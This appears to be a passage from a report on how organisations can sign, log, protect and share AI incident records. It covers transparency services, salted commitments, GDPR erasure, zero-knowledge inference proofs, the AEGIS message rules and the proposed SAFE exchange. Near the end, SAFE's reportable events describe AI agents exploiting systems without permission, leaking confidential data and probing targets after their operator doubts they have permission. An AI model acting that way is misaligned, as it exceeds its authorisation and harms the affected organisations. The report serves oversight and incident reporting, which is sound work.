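The comparison must not depend on the party under suspicion. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026), in *Fortress*, point out that a dishonest server can show two users different data and then intercept the messages they would use to compare it. Existing systems avoid this with a public bulletin board, a blockchain or an outside channel. *Fortress* instead uses people's contact lists, with an occasional meeting in person, but it assumes that everyone is always online, and it is not ready for use. Institutions have an easier task than strangers on a messaging app because supervisors and suppliers can already reach each other without going through the hospital, and a head is short enough to email.

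A split view is also harder to produce when someone else runs the register. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. The IETF published the architecture, known as SCITT, as RFC 9943 in June. Unlike the AI formats, it is an approved standards document, but its examples come from software supply chains and it does not mention AI incidents.

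Under SCITT, the hospital signs a statement and sends it to a separate organisation called a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains a proof that the statement is in the log, and a receiver can check this proof without contacting the service. If the record is too sensitive to send, the hospital can register a statement that contains only the record's hash. Birkholz and colleagues advise receivers to reject statements that have no receipt from a service they trust.

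A transparency service could show different histories to different readers. The standard forbids this but lets the log's designer decide how to prevent it. It also allows the hospital to register the same statement with several services. If the supervisor requires receipts from two of them, both would have to take part in showing readers different histories.

### What website certificates show about public logs

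The best evidence on such logs comes from Certificate Transparency. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to certify which key belongs to which website. These authorities record their certificates in public logs, where website owners can spot any that should not have been issued. All major browsers support the system, and it helped expose improper certificates from the security company Symantec.

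Comparing heads does not catch every dishonest log. When an authority submits a certificate, the log first returns a signed promise to include it, usually within 24 hours. A dishonest log can sign the promise and never add the certificate. Everyone then sees the same log without the certificate, so their heads match. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used an automated prover to work out when the system can identify everyone responsible for a bad certificate. The basic version can do so only if the log is honest. Checking the promises against the log removes the need for that assumption, but comparing heads does not.

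The supplier should therefore check that the record it received also appears in the log that the supervisor reads. SCITT makes this easier because its receipt contains a proof of inclusion, while Certificate Transparency provides only a promise of inclusion. To hide the hospital's record after issuing a receipt, a service would have to sign two conflicting logs, which a comparison could reveal.

In practice, few people make such checks. Treitz found no browser that asks logs for proof of inclusion. One reason is that the request would reveal which sites a person visits. Chrome checks a random selection of the promises received by users who have opted in. An exchange of AI incident records would involve far fewer receivers and would not have to protect anyone's browsing history, but someone would still have to be assigned to check.

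### Who vouches for the hospital's key

The foreign supervisor must already have accepted the public key as the hospital's, because a valid signature doesn't show who owns the key. AIREP ignores a public key that appears only in the record, since a forger could include one too. Abak leaves it to others to decide how a receiver comes to accept a key.

The receiver can collect keys in advance. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a trial program in which an AI agent must obtain signed statements before taking a risky action. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, the agent needs statements from the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and the body that licenses prescribers. A central hub checks each signature against a key it registered beforehand. Collecting keys in advance would work for the hospital and its regular partners, but not for a supervisor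 that has never heard of the hospital.

The hospital can also publish its own key online, as Sato's draft suggests. This takes little work, but anyone who takes over the hospital's website could replace the key.

Certificate authorities could vouch for hospitals' keys as they do for websites' keys. A SCITT service may accept a key if a chain of certificates connects it to an authority on the service's list, and the service must record that list in its own log. The weakness of this approach on the web is that a mistake by any of hundreds of top-level authorities can let someone impersonate a website.

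The hospital's national supervisor may be a better choice, because it already knows which hospitals exist and who runs them. It could sign a certificate for each hospital's key, and a foreign supervisor would then need only the national supervisor's key. SCITT would permit this, since each service chooses which authorities to accept. AI laboratories would be harder to cover, because many countries do not license them.

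### Replacing a key

A hospital has to replace its keys from time to time, and its records may outlast several of them. Reilly's draft requires the hospital to enter each replacement in the register, so that a receiver in 2034 can tell which key was valid in 2026. Hash functions can weaken over time. If the hospital changes to a new one, it must add a signed bridging record that joins the old register to its continuation, and have the outside services store that record under both functions.

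Someone also needs to vouch for the new key. In *Fortress*, a person's contacts accept a replacement key only after a majority of that person's other contacts have confirmed it, so one compromised contact cannot introduce a fake. A group of hospitals could adopt a similar rule, or call the hospital on a number they already had to confirm its new key.

Theft is harder to deal with, because receivers must decide what to do with records that the hospital signed before it happened.

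| Design | Effect of a stolen key on older records |
|---|---|
| AIREP | All records under the key fall to Core once the receiver marks it as revoked |
| Reilly's draft | Heads that outside services stored before the theft still protect older entries |
| Sato's draft | The organisation must sign all affected records again with a new key |
| SCITT | A service whose own key is stolen can return to an earlier point in its log and issue new receipts; the standard does not say how to revoke senders' keys |

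AIREP's rule is safe, but the hospital would lose proof of authorship for everything it had signed with the key. Reilly's approach preserves more of that proof, but it depends on knowing when the theft happened. If a thief took the key on 1 December and the hospital noticed on 10 December, receivers would have to doubt every record from those nine days, including the genuine ones.

### Which software produced the log

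A signature identifies an organisation, but the supplier may also want to know which software was running. It might suspect that the hospital was still using version 4.2 or had changed the assistant's settings. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce signed evidence of the software loaded in it. Producing this evidence is known as hardware attestation.

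Sato's draft has three levels of protection for the key that signs its audit records. At the lowest, an ordinary application manages the key. At the second, a separate process holds it, out of reach of the AI agent. At the highest, the key is bound to an environment with hardware attestation. A receiver can see the level in the signature, and should trust a log less if the agent it describes could have reached the signing key.

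Hardware can also help identify the model. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a receipt that links a model's identity to hashes of one input and one output. If the hospital had such a receipt for each of the 14 cases, it could show the supplier that version 4.3 gave the advice. Before relying on the receipt, someone must check the processor's own evidence. Similarly, under IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a signed receipt for a decision does not replace hardware evidence of the system that made it. Both documents are Internet-Drafts with no reported use.

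Hardware attestation cannot show what happened at the bedside, including whether the advice was unsafe or whether a nurse rejected it. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the evidence also has to come from the supplier, which may not want to prove that its update caused the problem.

### Test results

AIREP's published tests are the most detailed of any AI format described here. Abak ran 54 test commands before the September release, and all passed. They included attempts to pass off altered records and records with the wrong key as valid. Abak wrote the protocol, the programs and the tests, so the same misunderstanding could affect all three.

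Joel Hillier of the company Certisyn independently wrote a program to check version 0.2 records, and its results matched the expected answers in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was a record signed with a revoked key. According to the answer sheet, the signature itself should have passed, but Hillier's program stopped after detecting the revoked key and reported the signature as not evaluated. Abak attributes the difference to an error in the answer sheet, which is plausible, since a receiver has little reason to test a signature under a key it has already rejected. Hillier had the expected answers beforehand, so the test was not blind.

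Another developer, Emek Can Doğru, wrote a program that produces records for the older version 0.1.2, and Abak's checkers accepted its output on the first attempt. Doğru also found that the old specification allowed more than one reasonable reading of which bytes to sign, and that the alternative readings failed. Version 0.2 specifies the exact bytes, but no outside developer has yet written a program that produces records for it, so the two outside programs still cannot be tested together. The protocol has also not had a full independent security audit.

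### How fast the methods are

Abak did not measure AIREP's speed. Solozobov collected published figures for other systems that protect logs against tampering, then estimated how each method would handle full Decision Event Schema records.

| Method | What the published test covered | Published speed per second | Solozobov's estimate for full records per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Authorising AI agents' actions, one worker process | About 130 | 3–13 |
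| Merkle tree | Clinical AI logs, in short bursts | 12,000 | 300–1,000 |
| Hash tree arranged by time | Device logs, one server | About 700,000 | 15,000–70,000 |
| Blockchain with approved members | Secure logging | 3,000–3,500 | 100–300 |
| Secure hardware | Operating system logs | Over 1 million | 20,000–100,000 |

The published figures can't be compared directly because the systems did different work on different records. The hash chain looks slow mainly because its test included the decision to allow or refuse each action, while the hashing itself took less than a millisecond. Solozobov also acknowledges that the estimate for this method counts part of the overhead of larger records twice. In the test of the fastest method, the hardware had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, and its built-in counters wore out after about a million uses.

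A payment network would need one of the faster methods or shorter records. But the hospital could log all 900 of its weekly cases in five minutes even at three records a second, the lowest estimate in the table.

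## How a record hides models and personal data and can still be checked

The hospital can log every case, but it cannot share most of that log. When it shares an entry, it must withhold some values while still committing to them, so that it cannot substitute more convenient ones later. An ordinary hash commits the hospital to a value but does not keep a short value secret.

### Salted commitments

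Suppose the hospital identifies patients by eight-digit numbers and puts the hash of one patient's number in a record. There are only 100 million such numbers, so a computer that can hash a billion a second can try them all in a tenth of a second and find the one that matches.

Reilly's Internet-Draft, which has no reported use, avoids this by hashing each value together with a secret random number called a salt:

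c = H(name, salt, value)

The result, c, is a salted commitment. The hospital publishes c and keeps the value and the salt secret. Anyone who wants to test a patient number has to guess the salt as well. The salt has at least 128 bits, so there are at least 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. At a billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit salt with just one patient number would take about 10^22 years. The hospital also cannot later swap in a different value, because it would need a different salt and value that give the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256.

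The formula includes the field's name so that the hospital cannot present a commitment to "overrides: 14" as "patients harmed: 14". The draft also requires a new salt for every field. If the whole record used one salt, a supervisor who received that salt with one field could use it to guess the short values in the other fields.

The draft sets a minimum length for the salt but no fixed length. For some values, a dishonest sender could therefore shift the boundary between salt and value in the formula and open the same commitment to two different values. Receivers can prevent this by accepting only salts of one agreed length.

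### Opening one field to the supervisor

Suppose the hospital commits eight fields of entry 2, its record of the overrides, and the supervisor asks only what authority the nurses had. Following the draft, the hospital sorts the fields by name, which puts the nurses' role sixth, and places the fields' commitments at the bottom of a Merkle tree. It then sends the supervisor the role field with its salt and three neighbouring hashes.

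| What the hospital sends | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The name "role", the value "triage nurse; may reject advice alone", and the salt | Field 6 |
| c5 | Field 5: reason code |
| h78 | Fields 7 and 8: time available and time taken |
| h1234 | Fields 1 to 4: cases, harm, nurses' action and overrides |

The supervisor then computes:

c6 = H(name 6, salt 6, value 6)

h56 = H(c5, c6)

h5678 = H(h56, h78)

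root = H(h1234, h5678)

The draft requires the supervisor to recompute the commitment, follow the hashes up to the root, confirm that entry 2 contains the same root, and confirm that this entry is in the register. Without the last check, the hospital could have made up the entry.

The other seven values stay hidden, but each entry lists their field names, so the supervisor can see that the hospital recorded something under "harm" and ask for it. Without those names, a sender could open only its most flattering fields and the supervisor would not know what was missing.

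The hospital also names the supervisor in the response and signs the entire response. According to Reilly, this lets anyone trace a leaked response to the party that received it. Tracing works only if the leaker passes on the signed response intact. The value, salt and hashes are the same for every receiver, so a leaker could send only those, and a stranger could still check them against the register.

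Selective disclosure also makes it easy for a supervisor to ask for too much, since requesting one more field takes almost no effort. Reilly suggests that organisations may log the requests they receive, which would show who habitually asks for everything.

### Erasing a field

The hospital may later have to erase a value, although it cannot remove an entry from the register. Under Reilly's draft, it destroys the value and the salt, including any copies in backups. It then adds an entry recording which field it erased, when and on what grounds, but not who asked. The old commitment stays in place, so every later hash still matches. Someone who checks the register in 2034 could confirm that the field existed and that nobody had altered it, but no one could open it.

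Reilly correctly states that, once a field is properly erased, someone without the salt cannot try out values. This holds even if the value could only have been "harm" or "no harm", because an attacker would have to test both against every possible salt, and having only two values hardly shortens the search. Reilly's caution elsewhere in the draft that a commitment to a value with few possibilities "remains guessable after erasure" is therefore wrong for a properly erased field.

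The caution does apply when a copy of the salt survives. A thief who copied the hospital's file of salts, or a technician with an old backup of it, would need at most two guesses to find the value. So would anyone who can predict the salts because the hospital's software generated them badly. If the hospital opened the field to a supervisor before the erasure, the supervisor already has the value, and only law or contract can make it delete its copy.

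### What European law makes of the remains

Reilly leaves open whether destroying the salt satisfies a legal duty to erase. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes close to answering this in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines, published in draft in April 2025 and finalized in July 2026, treat a salted hash of personal data as personal data. Once the salt is destroyed, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data, provided that the algorithm remains secure and the salt was well chosen and never leaked.

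The guidelines treat "perfectly hiding" commitments more favourably and describe them as useless to anyone once the data and the secret are gone. In such a scheme, every possible value fits the commitment equally well, so even unlimited computing power could not find the right one. Reilly's formula does not meet that standard because, with a 128-bit salt and a 256-bit hash, almost certainly only the true combination of value and salt fits. The value is safe only because the search would take too long.

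None of this amounts to approval, because the guidelines advise against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain and add that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the GDPR. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. Parts of the guidelines also do not apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself, as the hospital might. The safest course, which Reilly recommends, is to keep fields that are likely to contain personal data out of the register and to use commitments for facts about the organisation.

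Whether a field contains personal data can depend on who holds it. The EU Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) describes one such case, EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular and passed some of them, under pseudonyms, to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because the pseudonyms may prevent the receiver from identifying anyone. But the board still had to tell the shareholders and creditors about the transfer in advance, because that duty depends on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected their comments.

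Suppose the hospital sends records with nurses' pseudonyms to a foreign supervisor. The records may not count as personal data for the supervisor, but they do for the hospital, and it must tell its nurses where the records go.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, apply the ruling to the GDPR in ways that matter for incident records:

- If the law gives a receiver access to identifying information, that access counts as a likely means of identification. A national supervisor that can demand the hospital's rota would therefore probably hold personal data even if it never asked for the rota.
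- If the foreign supervisor is likely to pass the records to someone who can identify the nurses, the records are personal data for both of them.
- A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal ban, although it can support technical measures.
- The people who might identify someone include colleagues, neighbours and investigative journalists, all of whom could read a published register.

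The consultation on this draft ran until 30 October, so the details may change (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The legal definition of personal data probably will not change soon. The European Commission proposed narrowing it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, based on its own reading of the ruling. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected that approach in February (Stalla-Bourdillon, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, 2026). In October, the Council settled on keeping the existing definition and adding standards for pseudonyms (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position.

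### The conflict over prompts and traces

The formats differ in how they treat the most useful evidence. Reilly's draft forbids prompts and outputs in a record, even as commitments. AIREP, Abak's experimental protocol, requires a hash of the input in every Decision record and has a field for a hash of the output. Investigators want the full traces, meaning everything the system read, wrote and did.

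Reilly objects that anyone with a likely value can test it against a commitment and confirm what the commitment was meant to hide. As with erasure, this is true only of someone who has the salt. The objection is stronger against a plain hash, which has no salt. Nobody is likely to guess a page of free text word for word, but a triage form with an age, a sex and a symptom code has few enough combinations to test. AIREP's hashes of such inputs would therefore need salts.

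The ban also makes it harder to verify evidence later. Suppose the hospital and the supplier have a dispute, and the hospital hands over the 14 patients' notes in December. If it had committed to the notes in November, the supplier could check that they were the ones the assistant had read. Under Reilly's rules, the supplier would have to trust that nobody had changed them.

The hospital could commit to each of its 900 traces with a separate salt, combine the commitments in a Merkle tree and publish only the root. The root would reveal nothing about any patient, and the hospital could later open 14 traces without revealing the other 886. A strict reading of Reilly's ban would exclude even this root from the register, but a witness could store it separately.

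A root makes changes to the traces detectable, but it doesn't stop the hospital from losing or destroying them. Someone has to keep them safe and decide who may read them.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The sender keeps the traces | Cheap, and no new copies | The sender can lose or destroy them, or refuse access |
| Investigators inspect them on site | Investigators see the originals, and no copies leave | Takes days, and the sender may limit the scope |
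| A third party holds them in escrow | The traces survive even if the sender deletes its own | Creates another target for thieves, and needs rules for release |

For routine events, the sender can keep the traces itself if it has published the root and is required to retain them for a set time. On-site inspection, like the outside review of OpenAI's agents, takes too long to use except in serious cases.

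Escrow makes most sense when the sender has a motive to delete the evidence. The third party should hold only encrypted traces. The hospital, the supervisor and the third party could each hold a share of the key, with any two shares enough to unlock the traces. The hospital then could not block access by refusing to cooperate, and a break-in at the third party alone would not expose the traces. Data protection law would still apply to the encrypted traces, since the EDPB regards encrypted personal data as personal data.

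Investigators could also run their analysis inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, and take away only the results. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked using such hardware to protect model weights, code and data as the fourth most important AI security priority. The method suits questions investigators can write down in advance, such as how often the assistant ignored an abnormal test result. It is less suited to open-ended reading because each new question needs another approved program.

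Some evidence formats leave out the traces. Glacis' *The OVERT standard for AI governance evidence* describes signed evidence that a safeguard ran on a particular request, which a third party can check without seeing the prompt or response. The standard's four levels of evidence range from an operator's own claim to independent proof. Glacis calls OVERT an open standard but names no users. OVERT evidence could show the supervisor that the hospital's safeguards were switched on, but the supplier could not use it to reproduce the fault.

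### What a record reveals about the model

Data protection law protects patients, but a supplier has to rely mostly on contracts and careful wording. Competitors can learn from a version name alone who supplies the hospital, and attackers can learn which hospitals still run a version with a known flaw. The name may also reveal that a developer has an unreleased model.

Reilly's draft publishes the provider, model family and version by default, but lets small operators commit to them instead. Other hospitals could not then search those records for the version they use. To solve this, the provider could give each release a random code and tell only its customers what the code means. A hospital would recognise its own version in a warning, but outsiders could not identify the version until a customer leaked the list of codes.

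A hash of the model file hides the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but anyone with the same file can recognise it. A competitor could hash every model that is free to download and find out whether the supplier's assistant is one of them. Even if the supplier keeps its model private, a changed hash would reveal an unannounced update. A salt prevents both, but it also prevents two hospitals from finding out that they run the same model, unless the supplier gives its customers the salt.

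The hash is also a poor way to find related faults. Changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so version 4.3 and a slightly adjusted copy would look unrelated even if both gave the same bad advice. The version name reveals more but is more useful for warning others.

The hardest choice is how much detail to give about the failure. If the hospital explains exactly which wording in a patient's notes makes the assistant ignore a test result, other hospitals can test for the fault, but an attacker can also trigger it. Security researchers usually tell the supplier first and publish details after the repair. In a hospital, that delay could harm patients. The hospital should therefore immediately tell everyone which version is affected and advise them to suspend it, but give the exact trigger only to the supplier until there is a fix. Other hospitals would then have to act on the warning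 without being able to reproduce the fault.

### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, the hospital could prove that exactly 14 of its 900 committed cases were overrides without opening any of them. The proof would cover only the cases in the log, so a hospital that had left out a fifteenth override could still prove that there were 14.

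A supplier can also commit to a model's weights and later use such a proof to show that this model, given a committed input, produced a particular output. It must commit to the weights before the incident, or it could choose a model that gives better outputs afterwards. The proof would settle a dispute over whether version 4.3 advised a discharge, but not whether the discharge was safe.

Until recently, this seemed too slow for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that a system called zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer (a token is a word or part of one). The estimate assumes 803 seconds per token. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token on a model of the same size, which implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once. After an incident, the whole answer is already known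 and the supplier can prove it in one pass, so about 13 minutes is a better estimate than 18 days.

Newer systems are much faster. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems take 0.02 to 0.9 seconds of proving time per token, and checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. Only two of these systems have reported times for running without a proof, and they were 10 to 1,000 times slower with one. The figures in the table come from *Sable*.

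| System | Model tested | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve | A large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56, counting only the parameters in use | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 | No |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different statements, so the table gives only a rough comparison. At FlashProve's speed, proving a 1,000-token case would take about 18 seconds for a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token. The supplier could prove the 14 overridden cases in about four minutes and all 900 in four and a half hours. The supplier would also have to commit to the weights once per version, which would take a little over an hour at the 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured with another system.

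Faster checks keep less of the model secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's whole calculation and then reveals a sample of it. For a model with seven billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The sample includes some of the model's weights and internal values, which a supplier might show to a supervisor but not to a competitor.

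A proof that hides a model's weights can still reveal something through its size. *NanoZK* (2026) addresses this by proving the model layer by layer, and each part of the proof is 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes however wide the layer is. Its tests used much narrower layers than today's large models have, and the time to prove one of the two main parts of a layer grew with the width.

For most incidents, a signed statement from the supplier would be enough. A proof becomes worth the effort when the supplier denies that its model gave the advice. Only the supplier could produce that proof, so a supervisor would need the power to demand it.

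### Leaks that cryptography leaves open

A record can keep every committed value secret and still identify a nurse or patient through what it shows openly. The EDPB's draft on anonymisation offers three tests for this: whether a record is unique, whether someone can link it to other data, and whether someone can infer something about a particular person from it. The EDPB wrote these tests for datasets in general, but they also work for incident records.

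| Leak | Example | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A burst of new entries reveals an incident before the hospital reports it | Add entries on a fixed schedule | Slower warnings and less precise times |
| Small counts | One override on a night with one triage nurse | Combine shifts, or withhold counts below five | Hides rare faults |
| Recognisable stories | A patient whose case was in the local newspaper | Use codes and broad categories | Engineers lose detail |
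| Links across registers | Two registers show the same version suspended within minutes | Commit to the version, and use a different case number for each receiver | Exchanges may count one event twice |

Reilly's draft recommends a fixed schedule for organisations that worry about timing leaks, but it also requires a new register head immediately after an incident or suspension. Observers can infer from an unscheduled head that something has happened, even if they cannot read the entry. The hospital could publish a head every hour regardless of events, but that would break the rule about immediate publication, and a receiver could date the suspension only to within an hour.

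Field names can also reveal information. If the hospital includes a "patients harmed" field only when patients were harmed, the field's presence reveals the harm even though the commitment hides the number. Reilly suggests including every optional field in every record, which takes only a little extra storage.

Small counts are especially a problem in a register that keeps every version. Suppose the hospital reports 14 overrides and later corrects the total to 15. The difference concerns a single case, and colleagues who remember that day may know which one, even though neither number identifies anyone by itself. Publishing corrections once a month would mix several cases together, but an exchange would then work with outdated figures for weeks. If an exchange needs only a total for all its members, the members can compute it jointly without revealing their own counts.

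A story can identify someone through a combination of details, even if each detail fits many people. The EDPB's draft gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. In the same way, a patient's age, unusual illness and discharge date may together fit only one person. Replacing the age with "over 65" and the date with the month protects the patient, but could also hide that all the unsafe discharges followed the update on 2 November. The hospital should therefore give the time since the update instead of the date.

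Links between registers can show that many organisations depend on the same faulty model, and Reilly considers them largely a benefit for this reason. The risk is mainly to small organisations with an unusual combination of suppliers, because a reader could recognise them from that combination without seeing a name. An exchange can reduce this risk by collecting the version names itself and publishing only those that several members have reported. However, the first hospital to discover a fault would then have to wait for other members to report the same version before its warning became public.

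## The channels for AI incident records in 2026

The hospital now has a record that others can check without seeing the information it must hide, and it needs somewhere to send that record. In 2026, it could find a message protocol with no reported use, an industry exchange that existed only as a proposal, and a private arrangement among the largest AI developers. Several laws also required companies to report AI incidents, but most would not have covered the hospital's week of 14 overrides.

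### Message rules in the AEGIS event model

The AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0004* (2026) sets rules for messages between organisations that use AEGIS software to control their AI agents. Each installation is a node, and nodes exchange warnings about incidents and new ways to get round controls. The AEGIS Initiative finalised the document in March. It belongs to AEGIS's own series of RFCs ("requests for comments"), not the IETF's. Like the other AI formats, it comes from a small group and has no reported use.

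Every message travels in the same envelope. The hospital's notice that it had suspended the triage assistant might look like this:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | evt-20261109-0003 | Lets the receiver discard copies |
| Stream and sequence number | Incidents, 1044 | Reveals a missing message |
| Timestamp | 9 November, 10:25 | Lets the receiver reject old messages |
| Publisher | The hospital's identifier | Leads to its public key |
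| Event type and format version | Incident notice, 1.2.0 | Tells software how to read the rest |
| Payload and its hash | The notice itself | Carries the content and exposes changes to it |
| Signature | Method, key and signature | Shows who sent it |

There are five types of event, each with its own compulsory fields.

| Type | Main compulsory fields |
|---|---|
| Policy update | What changed, when it takes effect, and the old and new text compared |
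| Circumvention report | The technique, its severity, what it affects and how to counter it |
| Risk signal | The risk, its severity, the sender's confidence from 0 to 1, and whether it is rising |
| Governance attestation | The period audited, a hash of the node's policies, and pass, fail or partial |
| Incident notice | Category, severity, time of detection, affected systems and state of containment |

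An incident notice would suit a quick warning to other hospitals. It has too little detail for a supervisor, because it includes the time of detection but has no compulsory field for when the fault began, who decided to suspend the system or whether anyone was harmed. The format also has no separate type for overrides. Minor versions may introduce new fields, so the hospital could add one for its 14 overrides, but receivers must ignore any field they do not recognise.

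### Replayed and missing messages

An attacker can resend a genuine message, and its signature will still be valid. Suppose the supplier repairs the assistant in December and hospitals switch it back on. If an attacker resends the November notice in January, and the other hospitals' software acts on such notices automatically, it will suspend a working system.

In AEGIS, the receiver rejects an event if it has already seen the event ID from the same publisher, if the sequence number does not continue the stream, or if the timestamp is more than five minutes from its own clock. The receiver must also check that the signing key was valid.

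These defences depend on what the hospital signed, and *RFC-0004* does not specify which parts of the envelope the signature covers. If the signature covered only the payload, the attacker could put the old notice into an envelope with a new ID, number and time, and the notice would pass all three tests. AIREP's older specification had a similar gap.

The sequence numbers also let a receiver detect missing messages. If another hospital receives message 1043 and then 1045, it knows that it missed one and asks for it to be resent. But by then the missing notice may be 40 minutes old and arrive out of order, so the rules against replay would seem to reject it. A receiver could make an exception for a message that fills a known gap. The AEGIS Initiative lists how to standardize requests for missed messages as an open question.

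### How much weight a sender gets

A receiver also has to decide whether to act on a particular sender's message. AEGIS Initiative's *Article VIII — Collective Defense* has each node score publishers on five factors: identity class, past accuracy, signal quality, audits, and reputation among other nodes. Software automatically accepts messages from highly trusted publishers and queues the rest for a person to review. If a publisher's official class and its score lead to different treatment, the stricter treatment applies. No message can compel another node to do anything, so a hospital could read the warning about version 4.3 and keep using that version.

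Scores fall while a publisher is silent. The candidate formula is:

T(t) = T × e^(−0.01t)

Here T is the score at the last activity and t is the time since then. Trust halves when e^(−0.01t) equals 0.5, which gives t = ln 2 ÷ 0.01, or about 69 units of time. *RFC-0004* does not give the unit, so trust could halve in about ten weeks if t is in days or in less than three days if it is in hours.

The document offers this formula as a candidate for scoring AI agents, and has left the final rule to a later document. It takes the formula from the same passage of another AEGIS specification that governs publishers. A third document, AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Trust Model & Actor Reputation* (2026), counts inactivity in days for users, services and models, but uses a constant of 0.0038, which halves trust in about 180 days. The choice makes a large difference to a sender that starts with a score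 of 0.90:

| Days of silence | Score with 0.01, if t is in days | Score with 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 180 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 365 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The AEGIS documents also give different starting scores for newcomers. *RFC-0004* assigns a score below 0.25 to an agent with no history unless its operator justifies a higher one, while the trust model assigns 0.50 to an unknown actor.

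### Should silence lower trust?

The AEGIS Initiative argues that nobody knows the current state of a publisher that has been silent for six months. This is a fair point about the publisher's security, because in that time someone may have stolen its key or the staff who ran the node may have left.

A sender's long silence is a poor reason to doubt its incident report. A hospital with a reliable assistant may have nothing to report for a year. When the assistant finally fails, the hospital's warning would arrive with a score of 0.02 and wait behind messages from hospitals that report every week. Lowering scores for silence would also encourage senders to fill the network with trivial messages to keep their scores up.

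A better rule would lower trust only when an expected message fails to arrive. The hospital could send a short signed statement every week saying that its node was working and whether it had recorded any incidents. If two of these statements failed to arrive, that would be a reason to telephone the hospital. AEGIS's governance attestation or the daily hash in Reilly's draft could serve this purpose. An Internet-Draft on behavioural trust at the IETF also treats missing attestations as a security signal, though it concerns AI agents rather than the organisations that report on them.

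The score should also affect only what software does automatically. A warning from a little-known hospital might not justify automatically switching off an assistant, but somebody should still read it the same day.

### Attestations for sale

The AEGIS Initiative's draft *RFC-0018* (2026) would also let an outside AEGIS node certify that a system met a named set of rules, such as the EU AI Act, over a certain period. A regulator would look up the certificate, check the issuer's signature, confirm that nobody had revoked it, and read what the issuer had tested.

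In the lowest tier, a company signs a claim about itself. In the middle tier, an established organisation must sponsor the company, and the issuing node checks a sample of its records. In the top tier, the node repeats the checks, weekly by default, and revokes the certificate if problems remain after 14 days.

The sample contains 10 records or 1 per cent of the total, whichever is larger, up to 1,000, so the hospital's 900 cases would give a sample of 10. If the assistant had acted outside its declared functions in 14 of those cases, a random sample would miss all 14 about 85 per cent of the time.

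A certificate in the lower two tiers lasts 90 days by default, but an issuer's old key can be used for checking for only 30 days after it is replaced, so a certificate could become uncheckable long before it expires. Any serious warning that names a system within the audited period blocks that system's certificate, so a company could lose the certificate by reporting its own system's failure and keep it by saying nothing. Certificate fees are also meant to be the network's main source of income, which gives the network a reason to issue certificates.

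### SAFE, a proposed industry exchange

AEGIS specifies a message format but leaves its users to decide what to report. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would instead require its members to report certain events to a body that would analyse them for everyone.

The proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations formed in late July 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which opened it for comment on 4 August. The foundation, which supports open-source software projects, describes SAFE as confidential, vendor-neutral and focused on learning rather than blame. It cites NASA's aviation reporting system as the model for SAFE.

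Members would report three kinds of incident, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes:

- an AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without permission
- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so

They would also report certain near misses. A company could not avoid reporting an event on the grounds that its model treated the situation as a simulation, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

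The timetable combines the accounts of Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers whose data may credibly have been exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, if security, the law and the investigation allow |
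| 90 days | Reports on repairs |

Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. They could keep this evidence themselves and give SAFE only the root of a Merkle tree. Otherwise SAFE would hold working credentials and attack methods from its whole industry, making it an attractive target.

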